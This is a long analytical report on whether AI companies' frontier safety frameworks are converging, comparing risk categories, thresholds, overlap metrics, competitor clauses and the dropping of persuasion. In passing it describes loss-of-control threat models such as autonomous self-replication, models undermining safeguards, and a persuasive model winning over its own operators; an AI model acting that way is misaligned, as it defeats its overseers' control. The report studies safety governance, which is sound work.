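# Will AI companies' safety policies converge on the most pressing risks?

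## The prediction and how to test it

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's policy for identifying, testing for and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023, and other leading developers followed. Each framework has a list of hazards, which differs from company to company. It is natural to expect these differences to fade as developers and regulators learn which hazards are most likely to do serious damage and narrow their attention to those.

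In most frameworks, the developer names several risk categories, such as cyber attack. For each category it writes a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to harm, and through whom. From this it derives a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Staff then test new models against the threshold. In version 2.2 of its policy, for example, Anthropic put one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy a weapon of mass destruction. METR, a non-profit that works on testing AI models, reproduces this example in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In nine of the twelve frameworks surveyed, the developer also says when it would hold back a release.

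Five risk categories come up repeatedly. The first is that a model could help somebody build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The second, cyber attack, is the most familiar. The third is harmful manipulation, the use of AI to distort what people believe or do at large scale. Developers used to call this persuasion. The fourth is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the limits set by its developer or user, in ways they cannot readily stop. The fifth is AI research automation, in which AI does, or greatly speeds up, the research that produces better AI. OpenAI calls this AI self-improvement.

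### How the practice began

The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) dates version 1.0 to 19 September 2023. A week later METR, then called ARC Evals, made the general case for such policies in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It argued mainly that people who disagreed about AI could agree on the policies, because a developer would have to stop only if tests found dangerous capabilities. People who thought the danger was near would expect real restraint, while those who thought it far off would expect little more than some testing. METR also saw the policies as practice for regulation, since companies could draft and revise them faster than legislators could, but said it did not intend them as a substitute for law.

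OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a "living document" in which it admitted that the scientific study of catastrophic AI risk had fallen far short of what was needed. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, shortly before an AI summit in Seoul.

At that summit, on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France. Each also promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it had chosen them, and publicly give reasons for any change in its approach. The commitments do not list hazards. A company could meet them with any list it could defend, so any similarity between the companies' current lists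 must have another cause.

By December 2025 four more companies had joined the commitments, and METR counted twelve developers with published frameworks. In 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these frameworks, listed Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and Inflection AI among the signatories that had not yet published one. Comparisons of frameworks include only the companies that chose to write one, so they may make the industry look more alike than it is.

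### Where the prediction comes from

Holden Karnofsky has written in more detail than most about how the lists might improve. He helped METR develop the idea in 2023. He is also an interested party, because he has worked at Anthropic since January 2025 and is married to its president. His September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, described the promises in frameworks as "if-then commitments". If a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if it has to. He calls the capability that triggers the promise a "tripwire".

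The primer includes a timeline:

1. Over the next one to two years, more companies, and perhaps governments and civil society groups, publish commitments of their own. Those that already have them run the tests, build the safeguards and find out what is practical.
2. From one to two years out, the emphasis moves to formal industry standards and outside audits.
3. Once the practices are mature enough for standards, "imaginably as soon as two or so years from now", policymakers write regulations based on what has worked.

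In the two years since, companies have published frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have moved to require them. Legislation has come roughly on schedule, but it is much less clear that the standards matured first. If a legislature writes a list of hazards into law before people have learned which ones matter most, it may lock in early guesses.

The best-supported part of the argument is that the early lists were guesses. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, observed that companies had published their thresholds "with little explanation of how they were arrived at". He thought it reasonable to make educated guesses and refine them, because thorough research on every threshold could have taken years while the models kept improving. The prediction is that tests and real incidents will show which threats are credible,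 companies will move staff and money away from the ones that turn out to be overblown, and they will revise their lists to reflect what everyone has learned.

Tests have been less informative than their designers hoped. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it reviewed its original aims, one of which was to create more consensus about risks. It reported some progress on this, but said that overall the idea "did not play out in practice". Its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, for instance, its models now passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to show that the risk was high.

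In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky acknowledges that he and METR had overestimated how well capability tests would inform the world. Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A model's failure on an easy test is decent evidence that the hazard has not arrived, but once a model passes, the test stops being informative and a harder one takes months. This matters for the prediction because such testing can keep a hazard on a list for years without settling whether it belongs there.

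Incentives get in the way too. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the earlier design tied capability levels to the safeguards Anthropic would need to keep risk acceptable. Karnofsky thought the company could not achieve the safeguards for the highest levels without a long pause in development. He says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models fell short of those levels, although he does not think the company made unreasonable judgments. He still credits the policies with some success in building common knowledge, because better test scores led to public acknowledgement of greater risk. This is an insider's account of one company, but he had little to gain from admitting the pressure.

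No prominent figure seems to have made the strong form of the prediction, that the lists will shrink to the most likely hazards. The designers of the frameworks made weaker claims. METR hoped that regulation could be "better targeted at key risks" once outsiders had compared the policies and developers had experience using them. Karnofsky said that further analysis "might shorten or expand the list" of candidate thresholds he had proposed.

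OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest. It says that the company has learned a great deal from its own testing and from outside experts, and that the new version brings "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". But this is one company describing its own list, and even this single case is hard to score. OpenAI went from four tracked categories to three, but it also added five "research categories", such as autonomous replication, for which it was still working out threat models and tests. The total either fell to three or doubled to eight, depending on whether the research categories are included.

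### Three claims in one

"Convergence" can mean that the companies' lists of risks become more alike, that they become shorter, or that the risks left on them are the most important ones. Any of these can happen without the others, though people often treat them as the same.

*Overlap* is the likeness of two lists. It has a simple measure: the number of risk categories that both lists share, divided by the number of distinct categories on either. For lists A and B,

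overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which runs from 0, when the lists have nothing in common, to 1, when they are identical. *Narrowing* is a fall in the number or breadth of the categories that a list covers. *Accuracy* is how far the categories on a list are those with the greatest expected harm, meaning the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

Suppose we know the true order of six hazards, from A, the worst, to F, the mildest. Two invented developers, Alder and Birch, each start with a safety policy that covers three of them. The table shows three possible futures for these policies.

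| | Alder's list | Birch's list | Overlap | How many of the three worst hazards each list contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A, D, E | B, D, F | 1/5 | 1 |
| Overlap alone rises | A, D, E | A, D, E | 3/3 | 1 |
| Narrowing alone occurs | A, E | B, F | 0/4 | 1 |
| Accuracy alone rises | A, B, E | B, C, F | 1/5 | 2 |

In the second row, Birch has copied Alder, so the lists match perfectly but are no better than before. In the third row, both developers have dropped hazard D while keeping a milder one. Their lists are shorter and have less in common, but are no better. In the last row, each developer has replaced D with a more severe hazard. The lists are as long and as different as at the start, but the public is better protected.

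Real companies may also copy one another's policies. One of Anthropic's stated aims was a "race to the top", in which its policy would prompt rivals to adopt similar ones, and it counts this among its successes. The companies' lists of risks also overlapped considerably early on. In December 2024, before most of the companies had published anything, Karnofsky wrote that to his knowledge every major effort to set thresholds or design tests for dangerous capabilities covered the same four domains or similar ones: chemical and biological weapons, cyber operations, persuasion, and autonomy. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025), a comparison on the forum LessWrong, finds that leading developers track "basically the same three" areas. This is evidence of overlap but only weak evidence that any company has learned anything, since the lists may have been similar from the start.

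The measure also depends on what counts as one category. In METR's survey, Meta covers cybersecurity and "chemical & biological" risks, while Amazon covers CBRN weapons, cyber operations and automated AI research. The overlap is 2/3 if "chemical & biological" and CBRN count as the same category, and 1/4 if they don't. Neither choice is wrong, so an overlap figure is hard to interpret without the rule used to match categories.

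Narrowing can also mislead, because a company may drop a category from its list for reasons unrelated to evidence about the hazard. It may have moved the work to other policies, as OpenAI did with persuasion. One threshold may stand in for several, as when Karnofsky left out some dangerous kinds of automated research because he expected AI research automation to give early warning of them. Or the company may judge by marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools or rival models already make possible. A hazard can then drop off the list because it has become common. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, warns that companies may repeatedly accept small increases in marginal risk, which could add up.

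A shorter list therefore counts as evidence for the prediction only if the company explains why it is shorter. The Seoul signatories promised to give such reasons but have done so inconsistently. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the documents against criteria for risk management, points out that without change logs and justifications, outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from a weakening of commitments.

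### What "most pressing" could mean

Judging accuracy requires a standard, and "the most pressing risks" is too ambiguous to be one. Three more invented hazards show why. The first has an even chance of happening in any year and would kill 20 people. The second has a one-in-a-thousand chance and would kill a million. The third would have a one-in-a-hundred chance and would kill 200,000, but no model will be capable of it for ten years. The first is the most likely and the second is the most severe. The third has the greatest expected harm once it becomes possible (2,000 deaths a year, against 1,000 for the second and 10 for the first), but it is also the furthest away. Any of them could reasonably be called the most pressing.

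OpenAI judges which risks matter most mainly by their severity. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at the company, told Axios that the purpose of its Preparedness Framework was to focus on catastrophic risks (*OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, 2025). *Preparedness Framework v2* defines "severe harm" as at least thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or at least hundreds of billions of dollars in economic loss. The strong form of the prediction, by contrast, is about likelihood, and a company that cares about severity has no reason to drop a hazard merely because it is improbable.

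Karnofsky's criteria mix several of these meanings. A good tripwire, he proposed, should satisfy five conditions:

1. It connects to a plausible threat model.
2. Cutting the risk to a low level could take difficult safeguards. If a cheap fix exists, the developer can just apply it.
3. Without those safeguards the potential damage is very high: a "nontrivial likelihood" of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, a "substantial likelihood" of one costing more than $10 billion, or both.
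4. The description is precise enough to guide the design of the hardest feasible tests.
5. The capability might emerge relatively soon.

The third condition is a rough test of expected harm. Karnofsky put no figures on "nontrivial" and "substantial", but if they meant 1 and 10 per cent, both routes would lead to an expected loss of $1 billion. For scale, he cites estimates of $10 billion in damage from NotPetya, a 2017 ransomware attack, and trillions from the Covid-19 pandemic. He says this condition excludes many risks, and gives fraud as an example. A model might be very useful to fraudsters, but early cases would push banks to improve their defences before losses grew large enough to meet the condition. His threshold is lower than OpenAI's in one respect. A hazard with a substantial chance of costing $50 billion could meet his condition, but it would not meet OpenAI's threshold unless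 it also killed or gravely injured thousands.

Unlike the others, the second and fourth conditions concern whether an if-then commitment is the right tool, so a hazard can fail them and still be as pressing as any on the list. The same is true of some of OpenAI's criteria. The company tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. A hazard fails if nobody knows how to measure it, or if its damage is slow and reversible. Karnofsky accepts this limit in the Carnegie Endowment primer, where he says that harms that build up over many small incidents may be better handled by noticing and reacting. A category's absence from a framework is therefore poor evidence that the developer thinks it unimportant.

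Karnofsky also warned in the same primer that the risks people now study may not be the ones that matter most, and that some important risks may not have occurred to anyone yet. If he is right, a process that tests only the hazards already on the list could narrow it efficiently and still miss the worst one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives most developers a score near zero for commitments to identify previously unknown risks, although OpenAI (2023) had included a process for this in its first framework. But Karnofsky also points out that many threat models call for the same safeguards, such as strong security for a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work), so a developer may be partly protected against a danger it never thought of.

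No one knows the true ranking of risks, which the Alder and Birch example assumed, so accuracy can only be judged indirectly. The twelve company frameworks and the lists in European and American law test for overlap. The histories of persuasion, of biological and chemical weapons, and of cyber attack and loss of control test for narrowing and whether evidence drives it. To assess accuracy, the report uses a survey of 272 experts, whose ranking is an outside check on the lists, and the record of nuclear reactor safety, where an industry had decades of operating experience to help it correct its first guesses.

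## Twelve company frameworks: what they share and where they differ

In December 2025, eleven of the twelve developers with published frameworks listed biological, chemical or similar weapons among their hazards, and eleven listed some kind of cyber attack. Only six listed AI research automation, five some form of loss of control, and two manipulation. These counts come from METR's comparison, which gives each company's threat models roughly in the company's own words. The table sorts these threat models into the five recurring categories.

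| Company | Weapons | Cyber attack | AI research automation | Loss of control | Manipulation | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | CBRN | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Magic | biological | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| Microsoft | CBRN | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| Amazon | CBRN | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| Anthropic | CBRN | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| OpenAI | biological, chemical | yes | yes | – | – | – |
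| xAI | CBRN | yes | – | yes | – | – |
| Nvidia | CBRN | yes | – | – | yes | unlawful discrimination |
| Meta | biological, chemical | yes | – | – | – | – |
| G42 | biological | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Naver | biochemical | – | – | yes | – | – |
| Cohere | – | malware | – | – | – | child sexual exploitation, discrimination, insecure code |

Some of the entries are judgment calls. Microsoft puts AI research under "advanced autonomy", so that category counts in two columns. Magic, a start-up that makes coding models, has no category called loss of control, but it lists autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself across servers and earns the money to keep running. Naver, a South Korean internet company, gives biochemical weapons as its example of "misuse", but may also intend the term to cover cyber attacks.

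On this sorting, Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon had identical lists. Meta's list matched that of G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi. The lists from Naver and Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, had nothing in common.

Cohere and the chipmaker Nvidia stand out because their frameworks include harms well short of catastrophe. Cohere leaves out radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because, it says, studies of their likelihood are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which quotes this explanation, gives Cohere the highest mark of the twelve for setting priorities by the likelihood and severity of harm.

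Cohere comes closest to the procedure in the prediction, but its list is the least like the others. This may be because its customers are businesses, which are far more likely to be hurt by insecure code than by a biological weapon. If other developers started ranking hazards by likelihood, their lists might look more like Cohere's, but few people who worry about catastrophes would consider that an improvement.

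METR's comparison includes no Chinese developers, and nine of its twelve companies are American or American-owned. GovAI counts thirteen published frameworks because it includes one from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Stelling and colleagues report that Alibaba and DeepSeek have neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework.

### How the lists have changed

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have all revised their lists. The current documents are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was still applying its 2025 document to a new model in August 2026.

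| Company | Earlier list | Latest list |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023: cyber attack, CBRN, persuasion, autonomy | April 2025: biological and chemical, cyber attack, AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: autonomy, biosecurity, cyber attack, AI research | April 2026: CBRN, cyber attack, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment |
| Meta | February 2025: cyber attack, chemical and biological | 2026: cyber attack, chemical and biological, loss of control |
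| Anthropic | May 2025: CBRN, cyber operations, AI research | July 2026: chemical and biological, misaligned AI, automated research |

The latest versions name thirteen categories between them, the same number as the earlier ones. The clearest common change is that three of the four companies now name loss of control or misalignment, whereas only Google DeepMind did in METR's December 2025 comparison.

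Some categories have also stayed on the list but changed in scope. Anthropic's weapons thresholds now cover only chemical and biological weapons, whereas version 2.2 also covered radiological and nuclear ones. Its research threshold has widened to cover any field where very fast progress could upset international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons development, although Anthropic currently tests only for AI research.

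Anthropic sets out four thresholds in version 3.4 of its framework, and none is specifically for cyber attack. But a legislative proposal on its website lists offensive cyber operations among four priorities for lawmakers, along with biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The two lists share only three of their four items, so even one company's lists can differ, which matters when comparing lists from different companies.

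It is hard to tell from companies' descriptions of their revisions whether a list has grown or shrunk. OpenAI described a sharper focus when it shortened its list of tracked risks in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its thresholds to identify the most critical threats, but that version of its framework had more categories than the first.

### Measuring the overlap

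OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the easiest pair to follow over time. In its first framework, Google DeepMind (2024) covered autonomy, biosecurity, cyber attack and AI research. OpenAI covered autonomy, CBRN weapons, cyber attack and persuasion. If biosecurity matches CBRN, the two companies shared three of the five distinct categories.

By late 2025 OpenAI tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyber attack and AI self-improvement. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework covered CBRN weapons, cyber attack, manipulation, AI research and misalignment. The two lists still shared three of five distinct categories, this time weapons, cyber attack and AI research, because OpenAI's list had shrunk while Google DeepMind's had grown.

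Then, in April 2026, Google DeepMind merged AI research and misalignment into a single domain. The union fell from five categories to four and the overlap rose to 3/4, although the company still covers both hazards. Other ways of grouping the categories give different histories:

| Rule for matching categories | First versions | OpenAI 2025 and Google DeepMind 3.0 | OpenAI 2025 and Google DeepMind 3.1 |
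|---|---|---|---|
| All weapons headings match | 3/5 | 3/5 | 3/4 |
| As above, with autonomy, misalignment and AI research as one category | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear counted separately | 3/8 | 4/8 | 4/7 |
| Weapons headings match only if they have the same scope | 2/6 | 2/6 | 2/5 |

Counting each type of weapon separately would show the two companies converging steadily, while treating autonomy, misalignment and AI research as one hazard would show no change. OpenAI's research categories include long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards. If these count as a match for misalignment, the figure for late 2025 rises from 3/5 to 4/5.

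Adding Anthropic and Meta gives six possible pairs. If Google DeepMind's merged domain counts as two categories, the average overlap across the pairs fell from 0.66 on METR's December 2025 lists to 0.55 on the latest ones. The entire drop occurred because Anthropic no longer has a cyber threshold. If cyber attack were still on its list, the average would be 0.67. The safest reading is that these four companies agreed on a good deal from the start and have not become noticeably more alike since.

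### Differences within a category

Two companies can list the same hazard and mean different things by it, as their thresholds for AI research automation show. One of OpenAI's thresholds is met when a full generation of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. Anthropic sets its threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress, if automation is plausibly a large part of the cause. A model that doubled the pace could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold and fall well short of this OpenAI threshold. Anthropic would also consider its threshold met if its models could replace its entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost. Google DeepMind asks whether a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that is improving AI, at roughly the same cost.

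What counts as a "cyber attack" also varies. Meta's category includes large-scale fraud and scams, such as an AI system running tens of thousands of fake accounts. Karnofsky gave fraud as an example of a hazard too mild for a tripwire.

The companies also disagree about how bad an outcome has to be to count. For misuse, xAI's threshold is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, according to Stelling and colleagues. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is far higher. A cyber attack that cost $5 billion and killed nobody would meet xAI's threshold but not OpenAI's, although both companies get a "yes" in the same column of the table.

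### How a hazard gets onto a list

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives four features of a risk that belongs in a framework:

1. **Heightened marginal risk.** The comparison is with existing tools, such as search engines.
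2. **Severity and scale.** The harm could reach many people or cost tens of billions of dollars.
3. **Credibility.** There is a believable route from the model to extreme harm.
4. **Velocity and irreversibility.** The harm could happen at once, or be impossible to undo, so the developer would have little time to react.

None of these selects for the most likely hazards. The Forum says that an improbable risk can still be credible, and that a severe enough outcome justifies including unlikely scenarios. This counts against the strong form of the prediction, because it suggests the industry is not trying to do what was predicted.

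The Forum sees consensus forming around CBRN weapons, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour, under which it groups misaligned AI and automated AI research. But its only evidence is that every member covers at least two of the three. The four features also leave room for disagreement. Google DeepMind includes manipulation even though it accepts that the harm would build up more slowly than in its other misuse categories.

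Few companies explain how they chose. Stelling and her colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They adapted these from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave equal weight to risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. They scored each criterion from 0 per cent for no mention to 100 per cent for an exemplary commitment, with wording such as "we may consider" scoring lower than "we will". One researcher did the first scoring for each part, and two others checked all the results for consistency.

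The median overall score was 18 per cent, and the highest was Anthropic's 34. On risk identification, the category most relevant to companies' lists of risks, scores ranged from 7 per cent for Cohere, Naver and Microsoft to 32 for OpenAI, with a median of 16. Nine of the twelve companies monitored between two and four areas of risk, mostly without explaining why they chose those and left out others. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10 per cent for justifying exclusions. No company published probability or severity scores for its risk models, so outsiders can't check whether a list contains the hazards with the greatest expected harm.

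Every company scored between 0 and 10 per cent for commitments to look for unknown kinds of risk. Amazon and G42 suggested that red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, might reveal new ones. Nvidia said it might test for "emerging risks". No company described a process explicitly meant to find risks that weren't already listed.

These scores probably understate what companies do. The study measures written commitments in one document per company, so it gave Anthropic no credit for open-ended red-teaming it had described in a 2022 research paper. Meta's new framework, which came out too late for the study, includes workshops where outside experts help identify new catastrophic outcomes. Frontier Model Forum members have also said they study how people use deployed models, partly to discover less obvious dangers. Still, a written promise to search for new dangers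 is useful because others can hold the company to it.

A company may also list a risk category without having done much to address it. Five companies named some form of loss of control, but the median score for processes to show that a model won't escape control was 6 per cent. Most companies that addressed the problem described research they hoped to do.

### How much the agreement proves

If eleven companies had each studied the evidence alone and listed biological weapons, their agreement would be strong evidence that biological weapons are among the worst hazards. Suppose that a company working alone lists a hazard 80 per cent of the time if it is among the worst, and 40 per cent of the time if it isn't. One listing then doubles the odds that the hazard is among the worst, and eleven independent listings multiply the odds by 2¹¹, or about 2,000. But if all eleven companies took the entry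 from the same source, their listings together only double the odds.

The real companies are much closer to the second case than a count of eleven suggests. Google DeepMind says the wider discussion of frameworks informed its own, and cites Anthropic, OpenAI, METR, the Forum and the UK government. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, and later scored it third of the twelve. OpenAI and Meta both require a risk to be "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable", and two companies are unlikely to have chosen those phrases independently. OpenAI may have taken them from Meta, which published its first framework two months before OpenAI's revision, but both companies belong to the Forum, so the phrases could also have come from discussions there.

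Laws are not an independent check either. Williams and Freund of GovAI point out that the frameworks served as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union.

Contact between companies can also improve the lists. Developers briefed by the same biosecurity experts may agree because the experts gave them good, convincing evidence. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company which adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 47 per cent for risk identification, almost three times the median. Copying of that kind would be welcome, but companies rarely publish their reasons for choosing a hazard, so outsiders can't tell whether they have copied one another's evidence or only the conclusions.

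### Clauses about competitors

Companies can also become more alike by weakening their safeguards together. GovAI found that at least six companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) explicitly or implicitly consider competitors' models when they assess marginal risk.

Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its safeguards only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 the company widened the clause to cover cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, and would press the US government to regulate. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, but it would first have to find that the change did not meaningfully increase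 the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

Both companies argue that strict safeguards achieve little if a dangerous model is already available elsewhere. Anthropic has since added that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

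Whether this is right depends largely on how attackers behave. Suppose five equally capable models have safeguards that stop 99, 98, 97, 95 and 60 per cent of attempts at misuse. If every attacker uses the weakest model, 40 per cent of attempts succeed, and the other four developers could relax their safeguards to 61 per cent without raising that figure. But if attackers spread themselves evenly across the five models, relaxing those safeguards raises the share of attempts that succeed from about 10 per cent to about 39 per cent. Each of the four developers would still be more protective than the weakest, as OpenAI's clause requires, but all five would have almost identical safeguards.

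Real attackers probably fall somewhere in between. Skilled and patient ones may look for the weakest model, while others will use whichever they already have. GovAI adds that an attacker could combine two models with different strengths to do more harm than either allows alone. It also says that accidents, such as bad medical advice, tend to increase with the number of users, whatever rival companies do. A company would also have to know how capable a rival's model is and how well its safeguards work. Developers struggle to determine this even for their own models.

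OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out the worst of these outcomes. But each company would make the assessment itself and could reasonably find its own contribution small. The Forum calls the resulting gradual increase in risk "risk creep". It also says that the alternative, a fixed historical baseline, could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

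Competitor clauses mostly affect safeguards, but they can also make listing a hazard meaningless. Under Meta's first framework, a model reached the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Once two developers had models that could do the same damage, neither would uniquely enable it, so the hazard could stay on the list without triggering that threshold. Meta now mostly asks instead whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe. It also judges whether a hazard is new by comparing it with what people could do without general-purpose AI, so a hazard no longer drops out of scope merely because rival models pose it too.

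## Persuasion: dropped by one company, added by another, required by law

Of the five recurring hazards, persuasion has had the least settled place on the lists. OpenAI tracked it from December 2023 until April 2025, then covered it again in May 2026, as "harmful manipulation", in a document meant largely for regulators. Google DeepMind added manipulation in September 2025. Anthropic left it out. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous and said it was consulting experts, but it judged the capability too poorly understood to include in its commitments. If companies revise their lists in response to evidence, these changes should follow new findings about how dangerous persuasive AI is.

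### OpenAI's original scale

OpenAI's first framework graded models by the kind of human persuasion they could replace. The main reason was cost. Highly persuasive material, such as a polished podcast or a one-to-one conversation with a campaigner, takes people a lot of work, but a model could produce anything up to its own level of persuasiveness at almost no cost.

| Level | The model's content is as persuasive as | What OpenAI expected |
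|---|---|---|
| Low | a low-quality article | little effect, because such articles are already common |
| Medium | a typical newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | help for biased journalism, election campaigns and scams |
| High | a "country-wide change agent" | dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | something that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | control of nation-states, extraction of secrets, interference with democracy |

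OpenAI promised to release a model only if it scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place, so a high rating for persuasion would have blocked a release. In 2024, the company tested how far GPT-4o's articles and chatbot conversations shifted people's opinions on political topics, compared with articles by professional writers. According to the system card, the safety report published with the model, the AI material was no more persuasive than the human writing overall, but was more persuasive in three of twelve cases. OpenAI decided that GPT-4o barely reached medium. It also rated GPT-4.5 medium in February 2025, two months before it dropped the category.

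The step from medium to high is large. Researchers can compare a model's article with a newspaper column, but comparing it with a "country-wide change agent" is much harder, because such an agent's influence presumably comes from reputation, followers and timing as well as words.

### The five tests

Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates passes five tests, which the company based partly on Meta's framework:

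1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: the company can run tests whose results closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker, using tools such as those available in 2021.
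5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the damage at once, or no feasible measure could put it right.

OpenAI said only that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", and referred to its definition of severe harm. It did not publish a result for each test, and applying the tests one at a time gives a less clear-cut answer.

Persuasion passes the first test fairly easily, since OpenAI itself described several causal paths in 2023. It probably passes the fourth as well. Although propaganda and fraud are ancient, the test also covers cost and scale, and OpenAI originally worried that a model could do the work of a large human workforce very cheaply.

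Measurability is more doubtful. Researchers can measure whether a conversation changes someone's answer on a survey, but that may not "closely track" the risk, because a model that shifts survey answers by ten points might or might not be able to change the result of an election. No one could ethically run the experiment that would settle this.

Persuasion most clearly fails on severity. OpenAI's floor is measured in deaths, grave injuries and dollars, so a deceptive campaign that swung a national election would not meet it unless people died or the economy suffered as a result. Fraud losses count, but the floor is very high. If the average victim lost $1,000, a model would have to help defraud 200 million people to reach $200 billion. A stolen election could eventually lead to a war or an economic collapse, but that harm would depend on so many other people's decisions that testing the model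 would do little to predict it.

Whether persuasion passes the fifth test depends on the case. A slow drift in public opinion fails it, because other people have time to notice and respond. A convincing fake that spreads just before a vote might pass, since few countries would run the election again.

On a strict reading, OpenAI applied its criteria correctly. But it had much the same severity floor in 2023, when persuasion was on the list. A footnote to the first framework defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severely harm or kill many people. In the same document, OpenAI said its categories came from an effort to find the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. The change from "many" people to "thousands" is unlikely to have ruled persuasion out. OpenAI may have come to doubt that persuasion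 could do so much damage, or it may have started taking the definition more literally. It cited no test result or incident that would show which.

OpenAI also applied a looser standard when deciding whether to track AI self-improvement. It gave this hazard its own tracked category in the same revision, partly because a rapid acceleration in AI could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". A model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests would surely have such consequences too. OpenAI could fairly reply that runaway AI research is special because it would outpace the company's oversight of every other risk, but a model that could win over its own operators would also weaken many safeguards.

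It is harder to see why persuasion did not become one of OpenAI's research categories, which cover capabilities that fail the five tests but could still "cause or contribute to severe harm". They include nuclear and radiological weapons, partly because OpenAI cannot fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. The 2023 persuasion category included tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access), and both now appear within research categories about autonomy and safeguards. But no category covers influence over the public.

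### Usage rules instead of thresholds

OpenAI has a better case for the removal than its five tests suggest. The company says it deals with persuasion in other ways. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, rules out using its products to manipulate political views. OpenAI also restricts their use for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates influence operations that use its models. It helps steer C2PA, which sets standards for recording where digital media come from, and has supported bills on the subject in Florida and California. It believes many of the problems need a response from society as a whole.

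There are good reasons to regulate how models are used to persuade more than how persuasive they are. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote an anonymous safety researcher outside OpenAI who thought terms of service were a reasonable way to handle disinformation. The researcher considered the risk less clearly defined than a weapons attack and hard to test for before release. Persuasive ability is also useful, and a chatbot that persuades a smoker to quit may use the same skills as one that cheats a pensioner out of her savings. The two differ in what they try to get people to do and whether they tell the truth, which a developer may not learn until people are using the model.

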